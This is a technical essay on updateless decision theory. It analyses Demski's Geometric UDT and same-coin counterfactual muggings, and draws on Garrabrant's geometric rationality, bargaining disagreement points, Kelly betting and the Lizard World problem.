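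Demski notes that some fixed prior can justify a policy reached by bargaining, but that this prior may not give a fair coin even odds. Here, if every dollar is equally valuable, the prior must give heads a probability of 1/101, because paying twice out of five can be best only if each payment has an expected value of zero. Under that prior all six policies tie, so the choice of two payments comes entirely from the bargaining.

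### What happens if the branches disagree

Demski's product assumes a disagreement point of zero, as if the agent would lose its $500 on both sides of the coin unless the branches agreed. But an agent that never pays keeps its $500 either way, so this report's own check uses $500 for each branch as the disagreement point. Compared with never paying, paying k times gains $10,000 × k on heads and loses $100 × k on tails. Any payment leaves the tails branch worse off, so the branches agree to no payments.

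Between these extremes, the number of payments depends on the disagreement point, which is the amount each branch would keep without an agreement. The agent still pays twice if that amount is less than about $197, pays once if it is between about $197 and $399, and never pays if it is higher.

Demski acknowledges that the branch that pays "simply loses out" because the other branch has nothing to offer it. Demski asks the reader to imagine, without giving details, that the agent sometimes agrees to pay as part of a larger bargain.

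Such a bargain can be constructed by adding a second predictor that uses the same toss in reverse. It asks for $100 once on heads, and on tails it pays $2,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent accepts this offer and also pays the original predictor k times, then compared with refusing both it gains $2,000 − $100k on tails and $10,000k − $100 on heads. Ignoring discounting, the product of these gains is largest when k is 10. The agent therefore makes ten payments, giving up half of the $2,000, and then refuses even if the demands never end. This gives the agent a reason to stop partway, but it depends on the agent getting something on tails in return, which doesn't happen in Demski's original story.

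### The same answer from ordinary updateless choice

The zero disagreement point has another consequence, also worked out here. Taking the logarithm of a product doesn't change which option comes first, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Maximising Demski's product is therefore the same as maximising

½ ln(500 + 10,000k) + ½ ln(500 − 100k).

This is the expected utility of a UDT agent that assigns heads and tails equal probability and has utility logarithmic in wealth. The agent in the example can stop after two payments without bargaining or a new decision theory. Before the toss, it would have planned to stop there, because a third $100 payment matters too much to someone with $300 left. Someone with a steady wage and the same utility function would keep paying every week, as calculated earlier.

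Demski told a reader that the example supported the intuition that muggings on one coin are less tempting than muggings on different coins. The logarithmic calculation also supports this. If the predictor tossed a fresh coin before each of its five visits, an agent that started with $500 and valued its final wealth logarithmically would pay after each of four tails in a row, and would refuse only a fifth demand that took its last $100. When the predictor reuses one coin, the agent pays half as many times because all the losses fall in the same branch. This difference comes from the same risk aversion that already distinguished the two series, and it doesn't support the idea that an unreal branch should count for less as time goes on.

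### Why multiply instead of adding

Garrabrant (2022) motivates multiplying in *Geometric Rationality*, his name for a group of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric expectation. The geometric expectation is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. For two equally likely outcomes, this is the square root of the product of their values, so in Demski's example paying twice has a geometric expectation of about $2,480, compared with $500 for never paying and $0 for always paying.

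Garrabrant regards a person's possible future selves as stakeholders in the present decision. Imagine someone with $100 who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and can bet on it at even odds. Betting everything on heads maximises their expected money but leaves their tails self with nothing. Garrabrant suggests treating $60 as belonging to the heads self and $40 to the tails self. Each would bet its share on its own side, for a net bet of $20 on heads. Kelly betting, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, gives the same answer.

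Under Kelly's rule, an agent risks 49.5% of its savings on a single coin that costs it $1 on tails for every $100 it brings on heads. With $500 in savings, that is $247.50, enough for two payments but not a third.

Another of his examples is closer to how the agent stops paying. Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city, so they agree to go to California if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't. When the job falls through, they still go to Atlanta, because the plan benefited Bob in the possible worlds where he got the job. Similarly, the agent with $500 keeps its last $300 on tails partly because its heads self would already have been rich.

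Alice and Bob violate the independence axiom of standard utility theory, which is roughly the rule that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what would have happened if neither had been available. Garrabrant is willing to give up the axiom, since the usual argument that violators will lose money relies on them updating once the job falls through.

He admits that his account doesn't explain the zero point. In his betting examples, the zero point is having no money. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later reconstruction of the theory, also notes that directly multiplying utilities assumes a disagreement point of zero. For Demski's predictor, that assumption determines whether the agent pays anything.

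### Geometric UDT

In *Geometric UDT*, a post from November 2025, Demski chooses the disagreement point on principle. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and takes as the disagreement point the policy π_b that an updateful agent would follow. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

∏ᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)].

Here E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of following π if Hᵢ is true, and ∏ multiplies the gains across all the hypotheses. If the agent considers only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off, the expected utility under each hypothesis is at least what it would have been with updateful choice.

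Demski's main example is the earlier choice between puppies and rainbows. With nosy neighbours, ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere, while an updateful system makes whatever is valuable in the universe it observes. The updateful policy is worth 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Making rainbows everywhere is worth 0 in the first case and 200 in the second, so Geometric UDT rules it out.

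Demski suggests that the two hypotheses might trade, exchanging some rainbows in the puppy universe for puppies in the rainbow universe. With the post's figures, this trade would gain nothing, because a given share of a universe is worth the same under each hypothesis wherever it is. The system therefore follows the updateful policy or one that ties with it. A trade would help if each universe were better suited to the other's product. For example, if puppies were worth 180 in the rainbow universe and rainbows 200 in the puppy universe, swapping them would double the value under both hypotheses.

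The chosen policy also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and contrasts it with the agent's "honest" prior, which helps to set the disagreement point. Demski therefore describes Geometric UDT as consistent with standard utility theory, unlike Garrabrant's version, and calls the link between the two a bit weak. The post presents the rule as an explicit model of some ideas from open-minded updatelessness, and suggests that one could restate uncertainty about values as uncertainty about which prior is correct.

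### Comments and admitted weaknesses

One commenter thought that always making rainbows was right. If neither hypothesis about values depends on which universe it is in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that the contrary intuition arises because the example leaves out people's desire to follow a good process for discovering their values, and treats them as just holding even odds on two answers.

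Demski agreed that rainbows would be right if the even odds fully represented what people wanted. But if people have true values that they don't yet know, Demski argued, Geometric UDT is better by those values, whatever they are. This is true compared with updateful choice but not compared with ordinary UDT, because if people truly value rainbows, making them everywhere is worth 200 and Geometric UDT delivers only 100. It protects against the worst case but gives up value in the better one. Demski thought the disagreement was about whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility.

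Another commenter suggested a simpler fix: the designers could tell the system to match its actions to the values it observes where it is, instead of trying to satisfy one set of values everywhere. That would remove the nosy neighbours, but Demski doubts that one should rule them out, since human values may well be nosy.

Hypotheses with exactly opposite values cause a more serious problem. Suppose a policy gains 10 under each of two hypotheses and changes nothing under two others whose values are opposite. The product of the gains is 10 × 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the updateful policy, so the agent is indifferent between the two policies even though the new one is better under two hypotheses and worse under none. If the prior is so broad that every set of values has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the disagreement point for all of them. Demski expects this to be common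 with machine learning and suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

A commenter also pointed out that the product of two losses is positive. In the example with nosy neighbours, a system that made neither puppies nor rainbows would lose 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other, for a product of 9,000. Taken literally, the formula ranks this above the updateful policy. Nash's requirement that nobody end up worse off excludes it.

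The same commenter objected to a variant in which Demski raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, worrying that improbable hypotheses would get more weight when gains are smaller than 1. This seems mistaken, because doubling a gain of any size multiplies the product by about 1.87 if the hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 and by about 1.07 if it has a probability of 0.1.

### Whether heads and tails are separate hypotheses

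Demski notes that a predictor can create nosy neighbours even if no hypothesis values anything outside its own world. For example, the predictor might simulate the rainbow universe and create or destroy puppies depending on what happens there. Same-coin mugging has the same structure, because what the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails. The applications that follow are this report's own.

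Suppose first that the agent has a single hypothesis, under which the coin is fair and the predictor is honest. The updateful policy refuses every demand and has an expected value of zero. With only one party to the bargain, the agent maximises its expected gain and pays forever, as under ordinary UDT.

Suppose that "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" are separate hypotheses. Refusing is worth $0 under both, while every payment loses $100 under tails. Bargaining therefore rules out any policy that includes a payment, and the agent never pays. The result is the same if the disagreement policy uses Thompson sampling, an alternative Demski mentions, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Once the coin has landed tails, heads has probability zero, so the agent always picks tails and refuses.

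The division into hypotheses matters even more with fresh coins. If each possible sequence of tosses is a separate hypothesis, then under one of them all of the next 100 tosses land tails. Always paying would make the result worse under that hypothesis, which is enough to exclude the policy even though the hypothesis is extremely improbable. Waiting for the first head before starting to pay doesn't help, because in some sequences every later toss lands tails.

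| How the agent divides its prior | Same-coin mugging | Fresh-coin mugging | Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis covers all results | Always pays | Always pays | Always pays |
| Each result or sequence is its own hypothesis | Never pays | Never pays | Always pays |

The finer division permits payment only where the agent gains however the coins land, as in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who accepts updateless choice only in such cases might welcome that, but it is hard to defend refusing to pay on a hundred fresh coin flips because they could all land tails.

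Demski says that raising each gain to the power of its probability makes the answer less dependent on how one divides the prior. This does prevent a hypothesis's gain from counting twice when the hypothesis is split into two identical halves. It doesn't help when the halves have opposed interests, since no exponent makes a loss on tails acceptable.

There is some reason to treat the coin's two outcomes as part of one hypothesis. A theory of how the world works usually leaves the results of particular tosses to chance, so "the coin is fair" is a more natural hypothesis than "the coin lands tails". A digit of π is harder to classify, but no theory leaves it to chance whether the digit is even, so "even" and "odd" look more like rival hypotheses. If they are, the agent would refuse to pay. That would match the intuitions of readers who pay on a coin but are reluctant to pay on a digit, but it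 depends on how hypotheses are sorted, which Demski's formula doesn't determine.

### The lizards at the table

Demski's 2024 essay lists as an open problem whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World for claiming too much. Under geometric UDT, the answer is mixed.

Suppose Earth, including its fair coin, is one hypothesis and Lizard World is another. In many imaginary worlds like this, the reward depends on the agent doing something that an updateful agent on Earth would never do, such as giving away a tenth of its income. Complying would leave Earth worse off than at the disagreement point, so an agent using Geometric UDT, unlike one using ordinary UDT, refuses no matter how large the imaginary reward is.

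Demski's lizards, however, reward updateful choice, which is the agent's fallback if there is no agreement. Refusing the mugger therefore already earns their reward R. Paying once would gain $4,950 on Earth and lose R in Lizard World. The agent refuses even if R is $1 and Lizard World has a probability of one in a million. At that probability, ordinary UDT would refuse only if R were billions of dollars. The lizards can take away the benefit of being updateless, but they can't make the agent do worse on Earth than an updateful agent would.

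A winning coalition could leave the lizards out, and the agent would then pay the mugger again. But choosing the coalition would require a criterion for which hypotheses to include. A criterion based on what the agent has learned about its own world would exclude the lizards, but it could also exclude heads once the coin has landed tails.
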